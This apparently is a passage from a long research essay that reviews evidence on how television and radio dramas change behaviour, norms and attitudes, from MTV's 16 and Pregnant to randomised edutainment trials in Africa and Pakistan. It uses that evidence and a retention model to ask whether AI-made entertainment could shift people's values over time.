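When a programme reaches a whole country on the same night, researchers cannot compare places that received it earlier with places that received it later. This was the case with MTV's *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about pregnant American teenagers and their first months as mothers, which began in June 2009. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (2015), Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine instead compared changes in teenage births between areas where young people already watched a lot of MTV, and so were expected to watch the show more, and other areas. They estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3% in its first 18 months. Internet searches and tweets about birth control also rose when it was on.

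David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner challenged the comparison in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2020). MTV's popularity varied with an area's ethnic make-up and economy, rather than by accident of terrain, and teenage births were falling at different rates in different groups during a severe recession. When the researchers allowed births to follow different trends according to an area's ethnic composition or unemployment rate before the show, the show's estimated effect disappeared. They also found an apparent effect when they reran the analysis as if the show had started years earlier.

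Kearney and Levine had replied to an early version of this criticism in 2016. They noted that their critics could reproduce every result in the original paper, and argued that within the period they had studied, 2005 to 2010, trends did not diverge before the show began. They also said that a false effect in one earlier period did not rule out a real change in 2009.

The critics have the stronger case about births. A method that finds an effect before a programme exists can't be trusted to measure the programme's effect, even if it works in some years. The searches and tweets are more convincing because they followed the broadcasts closely, but they show only that the series prompted teenagers to look for information. The Brazilian study passed the test that this one failed, since fertility there did not start to drop until Globo arrived.

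### From a few channels to endless content

The Brazilian and Italian studies show that entertainment without an explicit argument can change behaviour across a population, and that the change can last for decades. They are much weaker evidence that it changes values, since only Angelucci and De Sio measured value orientations directly. (Researchers have also run trials of dramas written to change people, which can measure attitudes more carefully.)

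These results are also hard to apply to AI entertainment because the new channels reached people who had very little to watch. A Brazilian family that got Globo went from few televised stories, or none, to a nightly drama that most of the country followed. Each Mediaset channel offered about 10 hours of light entertainment a day, compared with 3.5 on a RAI channel. The studies therefore largely measured the effect of adding entertainment to people's lives. Someone who starts watching AI dramas today is probably replacing another show, so the effect depends on how the new stories differ from the old ones.

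For that question, the differences between novelas are more relevant than the arrival of Globo. Women close in age to a heroine responded about two-thirds more than other women in the same places with the same channel. So changing the story may have an effect of a similar order to adding television. But one company wrote nearly all the dramas then and viewers had few alternatives, whereas today a woman bored by childless heroines can find something else in seconds.

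Having many shows to choose from would protect viewers much less if the shows favored similar values, as stories from a few AI models might. Brazil's novelas had different writers and plots, yet almost all showed small families.

Any effect of AI entertainment would also be harder to detect. Some Italian towns got Mediaset three years later than others, but most AI entertainment reaches everyone with a phone at once, as MTV's series reached everyone with cable. Unless a platform deliberately released AI entertainment in some places first, researchers would have to compare people who chose to watch with people who didn't.

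## Dramas written to change behaviour and norms

Entertainment-education, or edutainment, is drama or other entertainment made to change behaviour, norms or attitudes. Its makers decide in advance what they want to change, so researchers know what to measure. Researchers can play the drama in randomly chosen villages and an unrelated drama in the others, then compare people's survey answers. Listeners' tastes can't explain a difference between the two groups, because nobody chose which drama to hear.

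### Good, bad and wavering characters

The idea of using drama to change behaviour came from a commercial hit, the 1969 soap opera *Simplemente María*, whose heroine is a hard-working single mother. BIT, a British company that applies behavioural research to policy, credits the show with a jump in enrolment in literacy classes in Peru. Miguel Sabido, a Mexican television producer, tried to get the same result on purpose. In the 1970s he made *Ven conmigo*, which promoted adult literacy classes, and *Acompáñame*, which promoted family planning.

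In a Sabido serial, some characters behave well and prosper, others behave badly and suffer, and a few waver between the two before they change. In a serial about literacy, one factory worker might take evening classes and become a foreman, while another sneers at the classes and signs a contract he can't read. A third is ashamed to sit in a classroom with his nephew, puts off enrolling for forty episodes, and then goes. After an episode, a well-known actor might tell viewers where to enrol.

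Sabido drew on the psychologist Albert Bandura, who argued that people learn not only from their own experience but also by watching others, including fictional characters. To copy a behaviour, a viewer has to notice it, remember it, feel able to do it and expect some benefit. The good and bad characters show the benefits and harms, and the wavering one shows that someone like the viewer can do it. In a passage quoted in *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure* (Green, Wilke and Cooper, 2020), Bandura argues that viewers are especially likely to identify with characters who change, because they see those characters overcome similar difficulties.

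If Bandura is right, what happens to a character matters more than how often a behaviour appears. A husband who beats his wife in every episode and ends up alone and despised would add to Gerbner's count of violent acts, but his fate should put viewers off violence. To find out which behaviours AI dramas encourage, researchers would therefore have to record how the characters end up as well as what they do.

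Enrolment in literacy classes and at family-planning clinics rose in Mexico while Sabido's serials were on air. But the serials reached the whole country at once, so nobody can say how much of the rise would have happened without them. Randomised trials came later, and most of the best ones took place in Africa.

### A year of radio in Rwanda

Radio helped to incite the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed three-quarters of the Tutsi minority. Ten years later the organisation LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), to promote reconciliation. Censorship prevented its Rwandan scriptwriters from mentioning ethnicity, so they wrote about two communities that quarrel over land and government favours until one attacks the other. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace.

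Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, grouped 12 communities into six similar pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to hear *Musekeweya*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Once a month for a year, 40 adults in each community gathered over drinks to listen to four 20-minute episodes, about 16 hours in total.

The programme largely failed to teach its lessons about violence and trauma. Its listeners were no more likely than the health audience to believe that violence builds gradually, or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma. In group discussions, they blamed violence on "evil people" more often than the health groups did (17% versus 5%), though the programme taught that ordinary people become violent.

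*Musekeweya* did change what Paluck calls social norms. Someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40% chance after a year of listening. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about painful experiences.

*Musekeweya* listeners acted on this too. At a goodbye party, the researchers gave each community a portable stereo and let the group decide who would look after it. In the health groups, somebody usually suggested the local authority and everyone agreed. The *Musekeweya* groups were more likely to argue. Paluck counted seven dissenting opinions across the six *Musekeweya* groups and one across the six health groups. The numbers are small, but the participants thought the research was over, so they had little reason to change their behaviour for the researchers.

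The study's results suggest that the drama changed listeners' views on how to behave but not their explanations of what had happened to them. Researchers often cite the study as proof that drama changes perceived norms and leaves personal views alone, but its questions don't quite support that. Of the five norm questions about reconciliation, only the one on whether there is mistrust in the community was clearly about other people, as a question about perceived norms should be, and the two groups gave similar answers to it. The groups differed on questions about what they would tell their own children or what people ought to do, which are closer to attitudes. The unchanged "beliefs" were mostly theories about how violence and trauma work. Paluck took no measurements after the year ended, so the study can't show whether the changes in listeners' views lasted.

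### Changing what people expect of their neighbours

A Ugandan experiment separates perceived norms from attitudes more clearly. It grew out of a 2015 pilot in which Green's team showed villagers dramas that presented violence against women as illegal and wrong. Two months later, the villagers' views on violence and equality had not changed significantly.

The team then looked for something easier to change. Ugandans already disapproved of severe violence, and 86% of people in the later study's comparison group said others should intervene if a man beat his wife every evening. But 62% of the women in that group expected their neighbours to call them gossips if they reported it. The team aimed the new drama at that fear.

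The researchers showed three films, each between four and a half and eight minutes long, during the intervals of Hollywood movies at weekly screenings in rural video halls. In the first two, a woman's neighbour and family know that her husband beats her but say nothing, and they later attend her funeral. In the third, a woman in another village tells her parents about the abuse. They believe her, a women's counsellor visits, and the couple's relationship improves. The study covered 112 villages, and audiences in the comparison villages saw the movies without these films. Interviewers visited two and eight months later to conduct what they described as an unrelated opinion poll.

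Views on whether a man may hit his wife and on equality between men and women did not change. But women who saw the films were more willing to report a beating than women at the other screenings, by 9 percentage points after two months and 13 after eight, from a base of under 40%. They were also 11 points less likely to expect to be scolded for gossiping if they reported one. A woman could become more willing to report a neighbour's violence while still believing that a husband may hit a disobedient wife.

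The films may also have reduced violence. Over about six months, 21% of women in the comparison villages reported some violence in their household, and the figure was 5 percentage points lower where the films had played. This is the least secure of the findings, though the effect would be remarkable for about 20 minutes of drama. The researchers had not listed this measure in their advance plan. They had listed the number of incidents, which fell by an amount that chance could explain, and village health volunteers' reports showed no effect. Green and colleagues accept that the result could be a fluke.

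### Dramas that changed attitudes

*MTV Shuga*, a television series about young Africans' love lives, changed attitudes in a trial in Nigerian cities. Researchers showed young people either *Shuga* or a series with no educational aim. In their main paper, they found that *Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV than the other group and were twice as likely to get tested for it eight months later. Some viewers also saw messages about what other young people thought, and some watched with friends, but neither made a clear difference.

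The series also had a subplot about domestic violence. *Entertainment, Education, and Attitudes Toward Domestic Violence* (Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco, 2019) found that men who had watched the series were 21% less likely to justify violence after eight months. That is a relative difference, so if 30% of the comparison group justified violence, about 24% of the viewers would. Attitudes improved among people who remembered the characters in the violent plot, but not among those who identified with them. This is only weak evidence against Bandura's theory, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign who remembered or identified with a character.

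The study with the longest follow-up took place in Tanzania. In *A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage*, Green, Groves and colleagues (2022) invited about 1,200 people in 30 villages to hear a single radio drama lasting just under two hours. In half of the villages, the drama was about HIV. In the others, it was *Tamapendo*, in which a clever girl called Fatuma wants to stay at school but her father promises her to a rich older man. Three wavering characters, her mother, her best friend and the boy who likes her, start as bystanders and end by supporting her refusal to marry.

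Two weeks later, 82% of the comparison group disagreed that a father should choose his daughter's husband without giving her a say. *Tamapendo* raised that share by 9.7 percentage points. Green and colleagues describe the effect as more than half a standard deviation, but they use the standard deviation of village averages, which vary much less than individual answers. Using the standard deviation of individual answers, the effect was about 0.25 standard deviations.

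After 15 months, the difference was 2.6 points, or about 0.09 SD, which was 27% of the initial effect. An effect that small could easily be chance when measured with yes-or-no answers, but the difference was statistically significant when interviewers also asked how strongly people agreed or disagreed. Meanwhile, opposition to forced marriage in the comparison villages had risen from 82% to 90%, almost as large a change as *Tamapendo*'s initial effect. Something other than the drama may have caused that rise, or people may have changed how they answered a question they had heard before.

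*Tamapendo*'s effect on perceived norms faded sooner than its effect on attitudes. Villagers thought their neighbours were more accepting of forced marriage than they were themselves. On average, 15% of the comparison group approved of the marriages that interviewers described, but 43% thought others in the community would. *Tamapendo* narrowed that gap by 5 or 6 points at first, but the effect had disappeared by the final survey. Drama changed perceived norms but not attitudes in Uganda, whereas the change in attitudes lasted longer in Tanzania, so we can't assume that drama works mainly through either one.

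The effects in both countries were limited to issues close to the plot. Tanzanian listeners became more opposed to marrying off an under-age girl for money, as Fatuma's father tries to do, but not to marrying her off because she was misbehaving. The drama briefly shows Fatuma's father abusing her mother, but listeners became no more opposed to wife-beating. They were also no more likely to favour an imaginary candidate who promised to fight child marriage. A later Tanzanian drama had a political plot, in which villagers campaign against a corrupt deal between developers and an official. *Radio Dramas Can Build Political Support for Environmental Protection* (Rahmani, Emmanuel and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this drama with 1,360 people in 34 villages, which found that it could win political support for the cause.

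*Tamapendo*'s audience scored about 3 points higher, on a 100-point scale, on two questions about women's pay and girls' schooling. Because those topics go beyond marriage, this is the closest thing in these trials to a broader shift in values. But the change was small, and the evidence for it was weaker after 15 months. In Uganda, answers to similar questions did not change.

### Marriages in Pakistan

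The Tanzanian results are all answers to survey questions, whereas a trial in rural Pakistan measured marriages. *Father of the bride or steel magnolias* (2022) reports that researchers randomly assigned an edutainment programme about delaying marriage to men and boys, women and girls, or both. Child marriage of girls fell significantly in households where the programme targeted men, or men and women together.

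This result is important because the audience initially opposed the message. *Targeting men women or both to reduce child marriage* (2024), a later version of the paper, reports that 89% of parents in the study thought it acceptable for a girl to marry before 18. In Tanzania and Uganda, most people already agreed with much of what the dramas said. It is easier to make such people bolder than to change their minds, so those trials provide little evidence about stories that go against an audience's views. The Pakistani trial suggests that a drama can sometimes overcome such opposition. But men who saw the programme focused on what their own household would gain from a later marriage, so it may have changed their view of the benefits more than it changed their values.

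Researchers and residents of Ibadan, Nigeria, together wrote radio dramas that addressed the reasons people commonly give for child marriage, and support for it fell (*A Targeted, Co-Produced Radio Drama Series Decreased Support for Child Marriage*, 2026).

The table compares the trials with the clearest measurements. A dash means that there is no result to compare.

| Trial and exposure | Knowledge and factual beliefs | Perceived norms | Attitudes | Behaviour | Last measured |
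|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 16 hours over a year | Almost no intended change | No change on the one clear question | Changed on intermarriage, trust and dissent | More dissent in group decisions | End of the year |
| Uganda pilot, short dramas | – | – | No significant change | – | 2 months |
| Uganda main trial, about 20 minutes | No change in belief that intervening works | Less fear of being called a gossip | No change on violence or equality | More willing to report; possibly less violence | 8 months |
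| Nigeria, *MTV Shuga* | Knew more about HIV | – | Changed on HIV and, among men, violence | More HIV tests | 8 months |
| Tanzania, under 2 hours | – | Small change, later gone | Changed on forced marriage, with 27% retention | – | 15 months |

These trials show no sign that more hours produce a bigger change. Sixteen hours of *Musekeweya* shifted answers about intermarriage by roughly 10 points, less than two hours of *Tamapendo* shifted answers about forced marriage by about as much, and 20 minutes of film in Uganda shifted women's willingness to report by 9 to 13 points. The questions and countries are too different to prove that the extra hours had no effect, but the results don't support concerns about AI entertainment that are based on the hundreds of hours its users spend on it. A good test would give some people two hours of a serial and others twenty, in the same place, and ask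 them the same questions.

### Do failed dramas go unpublished?

Reviews that pool many trials mostly find small positive effects. Diddi, Kumble and Shen (2023), in *Efficacy of Radio Entertainment Education in promoting health behavior*, combined 20 studies with more than 32,000 participants. Radio dramas slightly improved knowledge, attitudes and behaviour but had no effect on what people said they intended to do. This is odd if dramas change behaviour by changing intentions, but it may mean that different studies measured different things. *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*, a larger and more recent meta-analysis of 377 findings from 77 experiments, including some on ordinary commercial shows, also finds modest effects, often larger than those of messages without a story.

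All 20 of the radio studies were published, so they may overstate the effect of dramas if journals prefer positive results. Suppose dramas shift an attitude by 0.1 SD, and each trial measures this with a standard error of 0.1 SD. Only about one trial in six would find a statistically significant benefit. If journals published only those trials, the average published effect would be about 0.25 SD, two and a half times the true effect. Small trials are the most prone to this exaggeration, and one experiment in the larger meta-analysis had only 48 students.

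Green's team is a partial exception, because it reported its failed pilot and said which of its later results were unplanned. Selective publication is also unlikely to explain its main effects on forced marriage, which are large relative to their margin of error. Selective publication is a greater worry for the rest of the literature. Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues screened 4,183 studies of health dramas and similar programmes for *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (2025), and kept only 39 after requiring a comparison group.

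Long-term follow-ups are rarer still. Green and colleagues counted 79 randomised trials of edutainment since 2014, and only five measured outcomes a year or more later. Researchers therefore know quite a lot about people's attitudes a few weeks after a drama, but very little about lasting values.

Selection also happens before a trial starts. An organisation is unlikely to pay for a large experiment on a script that bored its test audience, so trials mostly test dramas that somebody already had reason to think were good. The average drama may have a much smaller effect than these trials find.

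### Would dramas made with AI work as well?

These trials show how a drama affects people who hear it. To make sure people listened, the researchers brought drinks in Rwanda and snacks in Tanzania, where 83% of those invited came. An AI drama released on a phone app has to compete with hundreds of thousands of others. If 5% of a country chose to watch one as effective as *Tamapendo*, and those viewers were as persuadable as the Tanzanian villagers, national opinion would move by about half a percentage point. A platform could raise that 5% by recommending the drama heavily, so control over recommendations may matter more to a propagandist than the ability to make the drama.

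AI can clearly help with cost and language. Green and colleagues note that well-produced films shot on location in Luganda, the language of the Ugandan villages they studied, are rare. In a separate test, 84% of people who watched their films said the story could have happened in their own village. AI video could give thousands of small language groups dramas set in places that look like their own. It is less certain that the stories would also be believable. The organisation behind *Tamapendo* had worked in the area for years and based the plot on what local families told it. When an imam in the drama defends the marriage, Fatuma answers with an Islamic teaching that husband and wife should be social equals. A language model could write that scene if asked, but someone has to know which argument to ask for.

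Group listening may be harder to replace. Paluck suspects that it was crucial in Rwanda, because listeners heard the message and also saw their neighbours approve of it. Someone who watches an AI drama alone doesn't see how the neighbours react. Conversations with a chatbot character are even more private, since nobody else hears them. But *Shuga* worked about as well however people watched it, so watching alone may be enough to change knowledge or personal attitudes. Solitary viewing seems most likely to weaken a drama's effect on perceived norms, though viewers might pick those up from comments under a video instead.

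It is also unclear how much the audience's trust in a drama's sponsor matters, because these trials didn't compare sponsors. Researchers could test this cheaply by playing the same recording in every village and naming a local charity as the sponsor in some, a foreign government in others and an AI company in the rest.

The biggest difference is in purpose. Each of these dramas had a goal its makers could state in a sentence, and the most convincing changes in behaviour involved a specific act, such as taking an HIV test. Green and colleagues also describe a Nigerian feature film that encouraged viewers to report corruption and brought in hundreds of reports. A government could give an AI studio the same sort of brief, so the trials are fairly good evidence that deliberate steering could work when the goal is narrow.

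These dramas are much weaker evidence for unplanned drift. Two-thirds of *Tamapendo*'s audience said afterwards that it was about early or forced marriage, and most of the rest mentioned gender or family. Audiences would not say that a thousand AI romances were about small families just because the happy couples tended to have one child. If drama works by showing a character who faces a choice and is rewarded for it, as Bandura thought, a slight background pattern might have very little effect. The childless heroines in Brazil's soap operas are evidence that such a pattern can matter, but no trial has isolated the effect of one.

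A trial could compare three new versions of a serial like *Tamapendo*. Human writers would write the first and an AI model the second, both from the same brief about forced marriage. The model would also write the third, about a village family, but with no instructions about marriage, and researchers would record how the daughters' marriages turn out in the story. Comparing the first two would show whether the AI script changes listeners' attitudes as much as the human one. If the third also changed attitudes, it would show that a story can do so without anyone intending it.

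## How a story changes a mind, and whether the change lasts

Trials like the one of *Tamapendo* show that a drama can change attitudes, but not which part of the drama changes them. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms. If stories persuade by absorbing people, any gripping AI drama could do it, but if they persuade through affection for characters, a chatbot character that someone talks to every night may have more influence. Whichever mechanism is right, a change that disappears within weeks can't build into new values unless something keeps renewing it.

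### Getting lost in a story

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, as a state in which a person's attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the story's world. A transported reader may not notice somebody coming into the room and, more importantly, may lose touch for a while with facts that contradict the story. Green and Brock measured transportation by having readers rate 15 statements on a seven-point scale, including ones about whether they could easily picture the events and whether their minds wandered.

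In one experiment, 97 people read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death while she is at a shopping mall with her college-age sibling. The more absorbed readers agreed more with beliefs that the story implied and thought better of its main characters. In a second experiment, absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the text.

But people who already think that public places are dangerous may find a story like this more gripping, so their beliefs may cause the absorption. In their fourth experiment, with 258 people, Green and Brock addressed this by giving readers different instructions on how to read. Instructions that reduced absorption also reduced agreement with the story. This is better evidence that absorption affects beliefs, although an instruction that distracts people from a story may also make them miss its point.

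Even if absorption helps, it may explain little of a story's persuasive effect. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 experiments that compared a story with a message without a plot, such as a brochure. Immediately afterwards, the story had changed people by 0.14 SD more. In the few studies that measured transportation (absorption in the story), it accounted for only about 0.01 of that advantage. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a studio could make its AI dramas much more absorbing without making them much more persuasive.

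### Arguing back and growing fond of characters

The most influential general theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model, holds that lasting change comes from thinking hard about a message's arguments. In 2002 Michael Slater and Donna Rouner adapted it to stories. They proposed that people following a plot argue back less because they are less aware that anyone is trying to persuade them and don't want to interrupt their enjoyment. A teenager who would look for flaws in a lecture on contraception might not do so while watching a drama about a pregnant classmate.

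In *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program* (2010), Moyer-Gusé and Nabi used a drama that dealt with unplanned pregnancy to test the theory that viewers who are involved in a story argue back less. Viewers who identified with the characters, sharing their point of view, argued back less. They also saw themselves as more at risk of an unplanned pregnancy, though only two weeks later. But viewers who were more absorbed in the story argued back more, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Perhaps people who care how a story ends also quarrel with the choices its characters make. If so, people can be absorbed in a story without accepting everything they see.

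Affection for characters may matter more than absorption in the story. Green and Brock suggest that a character can be a source of information inside the story, so readers who like her give weight to her beliefs, much as they would to a friend's. That would make long serials and chatbot characters more influential than short videos, since affection takes time to grow. But the evidence is weak, because researchers have only measured who identified with a character, and the results of *MTV Shuga* in Nigeria didn't support the idea.

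A better experiment would keep the plot the same and change which character holds which opinion. In one version of a serial, the funny, generous sister wants a small family and the tiresome sister wants a large one. In the other, they swap views. If affection for a character persuades viewers, the two audiences' opinions should shift in opposite directions.

If stories worked mainly by stopping people from arguing back, they should also persuade much better than plain messages with the same content. *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*, the meta-analysis of 77 experiments, found 14 that made this comparison using radio, television or film. The stories were more persuasive by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but the margin of error runs from −0.13 to 0.60, so they may have no advantage. The paper suggests that the main strength of stories may be that people choose to watch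 them.

### Picking up false facts

Stories also change beliefs that have nothing to do with their plots. In 1991 Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice gave people "The Kidnapping", a short story about a student whose parents and friends stage his kidnapping. The characters make claims about the world, half of them false, such as that most mental illness is contagious. Readers who had seen the false version of a claim took longer to judge whether the claim was true.

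Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, used a German version of the story to test whether such effects last. They moved it to Heidelberg, added a romance and wrote two variants, each with eight true and eight false claims. A claim that was true in one variant was false in the other. Of the 81 participants, 58 read one of these variants and 23 read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated their agreement with the claims on a nine-point scale that day, and the other half two weeks later.

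True claims had no clear effect, presumably because most people already believed them. False claims lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points the same day and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Psychologists call this growth over time a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget where they learned something faster than they forget what they learned. For example, a reader might at first discount a claim about toothbrushing because it came from a novel, then two weeks later remember the claim but forget where she read it.

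If that explanation is right, labels on AI dramas may protect viewers less as time passes, because viewers could forget the label but keep the belief. Appel and Richter propose testing the explanation by reminding people of the source when asking for their opinion. The reminder should make the sleeper effect disappear.

The growth is less certain than the title implies. Different people answered at the two times, with only 29 in each group. The increase from 0.34 to 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could easily explain it. Appel and Richter's significant result is for the gap between true and false claims, which grew by 0.42 points. About a third of that came from people agreeing slightly more with the true claims, which isn't the effect in question. The experiment is good evidence that false beliefs from a story can last two weeks, but much weaker evidence that they get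 stronger.

These were also facts that few people care about. Nobody's friendships or faith depend on whether toothbrushing is good for the gums, so readers had little reason to defend their earlier beliefs. A lasting view of how to live is probably harder to change this way.

### The average effect

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found that exposure to a story had an average correlation of .17 with beliefs that matched the story (37 studies) and .19 with matching attitudes (40 studies). Those correlations correspond to differences of about 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations between people who got the story and people who didn't.

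The average effect in the newer meta-analysis is 0.24 standard deviations. The effect is 0.32 for beliefs, 0.28 for attitudes, 0.21 for behaviour and 0.06 for perceived norms. Only eight studies measured perceived norms, so that effect could be several times larger or zero.

| Where the experiment took place | Average effect (SD) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
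| Online | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.57 |
| Field | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |

The field figure is the most relevant to AI entertainment, because those experiments come closest to how people normally watch and listen.

The meta-analysis also found almost the same effect for dramas made to change people (0.23 SD) as for ordinary entertainment (0.24 SD). This seems to support the idea that stories can shift views without anyone intending it, though the real effect of ordinary entertainment is probably smaller than 0.24 SD. Researchers tested ordinary entertainment mostly in laboratories, where effects are larger. They also picked films with an obvious theme, such as a character with schizophrenia, and measured views on that theme. And where a study made no clear prediction, the meta-analysis counted the size of the change regardless of its direction, so some random variation will look like an effect.

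The paper adds in a footnote that it found few examples of stories broadly changing people's value orientations. Attitudes mostly changed on the specific issue in the story, as they did in Tanzania and Uganda. So neither 0.24 SD nor even 0.11 SD is a sound estimate of how far a story changes people's values.

### Does calling it fiction help?

People trust fiction less than journalism. When the psychologists Markus Appel and Barbara Maleckar asked people how trustworthy they expected each to be, the ratings differed by about 1.5 standard deviations. But whether a story is labeled fact or fiction seems to make little difference to how much it persuades. Green and Brock told some readers that a story was fact and others that it was fiction, and the two groups were generally equally absorbed and changed their beliefs by about the same amount. Braddock and Dillard compared results across studies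 and found no sign that fiction and non-fiction differ in how much they change beliefs.

In *Can fictional stories beat the congeniality bias*, Appel, Gabel and colleagues found that people preferred to read stories that agreed with their views, and that labeling a story as fiction made no difference to that preference. They were testing whether someone who would never open a newspaper report sympathetic to refugees, for example, might try a short story. They ran two experiments of more than 1,300 people each, one about refugees and one about religious faith. They described the same story to some participants as fiction and to others as a journalist's report, then asked how much they would like to read it.

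These results count against the claim that people lower their guard for fiction. But Appel and colleagues told participants in advance how the story portrayed refugees or faith, and measured only what people said they would like to read. The description of a time-travel comedy doesn't usually mention how it portrays family size. Viewers can't avoid a slant they can't see, so the experiments apply more to stories with an open message than to drift. Participants' attitudes also affected how much they wanted to read a positive story about refugees or faith, but not a negative one. A drama that makes a group look bad may therefore reach that group's sympathisers as easily as its critics.

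### How quickly the change fades

Green and Appel (2024) write that stories change people "at least temporarily". It is hard to establish how long the change lasts, because more than half of the studies in the 2025 meta-analysis measured people only once, straight after the story. The average effect was 0.27 SD in immediate measurements and 0.20 SD in measurements taken between a week and two years later. The small difference is weak evidence that the effect fades very slowly, because the two averages come largely from different studies. In almost all the studies that measured people at both times, the effect declined.

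Oschatz and Marker found that stories had an advantage over other messages of 0.14 SD at first and 0.16 SD at follow-up, an average of two months later. The stories' effect could still have faded during that time. If it fell from 0.30 to 0.20 SD while the other messages' effect fell from 0.16 to 0.04 SD, the advantage would still grow from 0.14 to 0.16 SD. But unless the other messages backfired, the result suggests that the stories still had an average effect of at least about 0.16 SD at follow-up.

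The gap may not last much longer than that. Follow-ups ranged from one to 180 days, and the gap was 0.002 SD smaller for each extra day. Oschatz and Marker call this close to zero, but over 60 days it adds up to 0.12 SD, most of the gap. They also found no clear evidence that transportation explained the gap at follow-up, so a gripping story doesn't necessarily have a lasting effect.

### Most adults go back to where they were

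Surveys that follow the same people for years offer a different kind of evidence. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examines whether adults change their minds or just give varying answers around a fixed position. It uses the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that questioned the same people three times, two years apart.

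Suppose that a woman says in 2008 that most people can be trusted and in 2010 that they can't. If she has really changed her mind, her 2010 answer should be the better guide to what she says in 2012. If she has a settled position and one answer was a passing mood or a mistake, both answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey put this into an equation:

predicted third answer = *α* + *β*[*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer].

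Here *α* is a constant and *β* measures how consistent people are overall. The important number is *φ*, which is 0.5 when the two earlier answers are equally informative, as they would be if people's positions were settled. Values nearer 1 mean that changes last.

For most of the 183 questions and scales, *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% showed no sign of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If everyone's position were settled, about half of those 257, or 129, would be expected to give the new answer again in the third interview. The actual number was 147, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

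Their follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), used a different statistical method and analysed each question separately in each of the survey's three panels. Settled positions explained the answers better in 71% of the 536 cases, lasting change explained them better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

This evidence seriously weakens the case that a few years of AI dramas would remake adults' values. The Americans surveyed lived with television, films and social media throughout the study, yet on most questions very few of them changed their views permanently. Their attitudes seem to have settled before they were first surveyed, at age 18 or older.

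Some people did make lasting changes on certain questions, though. These included the ideal number of children, whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves, and all six questions about gay rights, a subject on which political leaders were changing their position at the time. Where lasting change varied with age, it was mostly more common among people aged 30 or under. People over 30 showed no sign of lasting change on whether people can be trusted.

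The first method would also miss a shift in which entertainment moved everyone in the same direction by the same amount, because the constant *α* would absorb it and *φ* would stay at 0.5. In the 2021 paper, however, a model with no change in the average answer over the four years was an acceptable fit in 83% of cases. This makes large common shifts unlikely on most subjects, but small ones are still possible.

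### Why retention decides the matter

Retention is the share of an initial change that is still present after a stated time. Suppose that each month of viewing moves a person by an amount *e*, and that a share *r* of the accumulated change survives to the next month. After one month, the total is *e*. After two it is *e* + *re*, and after three it is *e* + *re* + *r*²*e*. After *n* months, the total is

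*e*(1 − *rⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *r*),

which approaches *e* ÷ (1 − *r*) if the viewing continues.

| Monthly retention *r* | Total approached | Months to reach 90% of it | Share left two years after viewing stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7*e* | 3 | Almost none |
| 0.85 | 6.7*e* | 15 | 2% |
| 0.91 | 11*e* | 25 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20*e* | 45 | 29% |

Suppose a month of AI dramas moves viewers by 0.01 SD, an effect so small that an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it. If *r* is 0.4, years of viewing move them by less than 0.02 SD, which is little cause for worry. If *r* is 0.95, years of viewing move them by 0.2 SD, which is a substantial shift for a whole country. An experiment that measured viewers only at the end of the first month would give the same result in both cases, even though the long-run effects differ by a factor of 12.

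The evidence on *r* is thin. Trials of political conversations with AI models suggest it is near 0.4. *Tamapendo*'s effect on attitudes to forced marriage fell to 27% of its initial size between two weeks and 15 months. If it faded by the same proportion each month, monthly retention was about 0.91, but the remaining effect was so small that this estimate could be far from the true value.

We can't tell from the panel evidence which of these numbers is right. The interviews were two years apart, and even at a monthly retention of 0.85, only 2% of a change would remain by the next interview, so the person would appear to have returned to a settled position. Kiley and Vaisey's results do make it unlikely that many adults keep nearly all of a change for years. They don't rule out changes that last for months and then fade, and regular viewing could keep renewing such changes.

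A settled position might even be partly the result of steady exposure. Someone who has watched similar dramas for ten years has already reached the limit of *e* ÷ (1 − *r*), so further viewing only keeps her there, and a panel study would record no change. If AI stories with a different slant replaced her usual dramas, her views would start to move towards a new level. Gerbner made a similar argument, that television might work mostly by keeping people's views as they are.

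The formula also implies that if one drama a month had the average field effect of 0.11 SD, with retention of 0.95, regular viewers would move by more than 2 SD. Heavy and light television viewers differ by only about 0.22 SD, and television may not have caused all of that difference. So an ordinary drama must have a much smaller effect than the ones in trials, its effect must fade faster, or the effects of different dramas must cancel out.

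### Where the formula could fail

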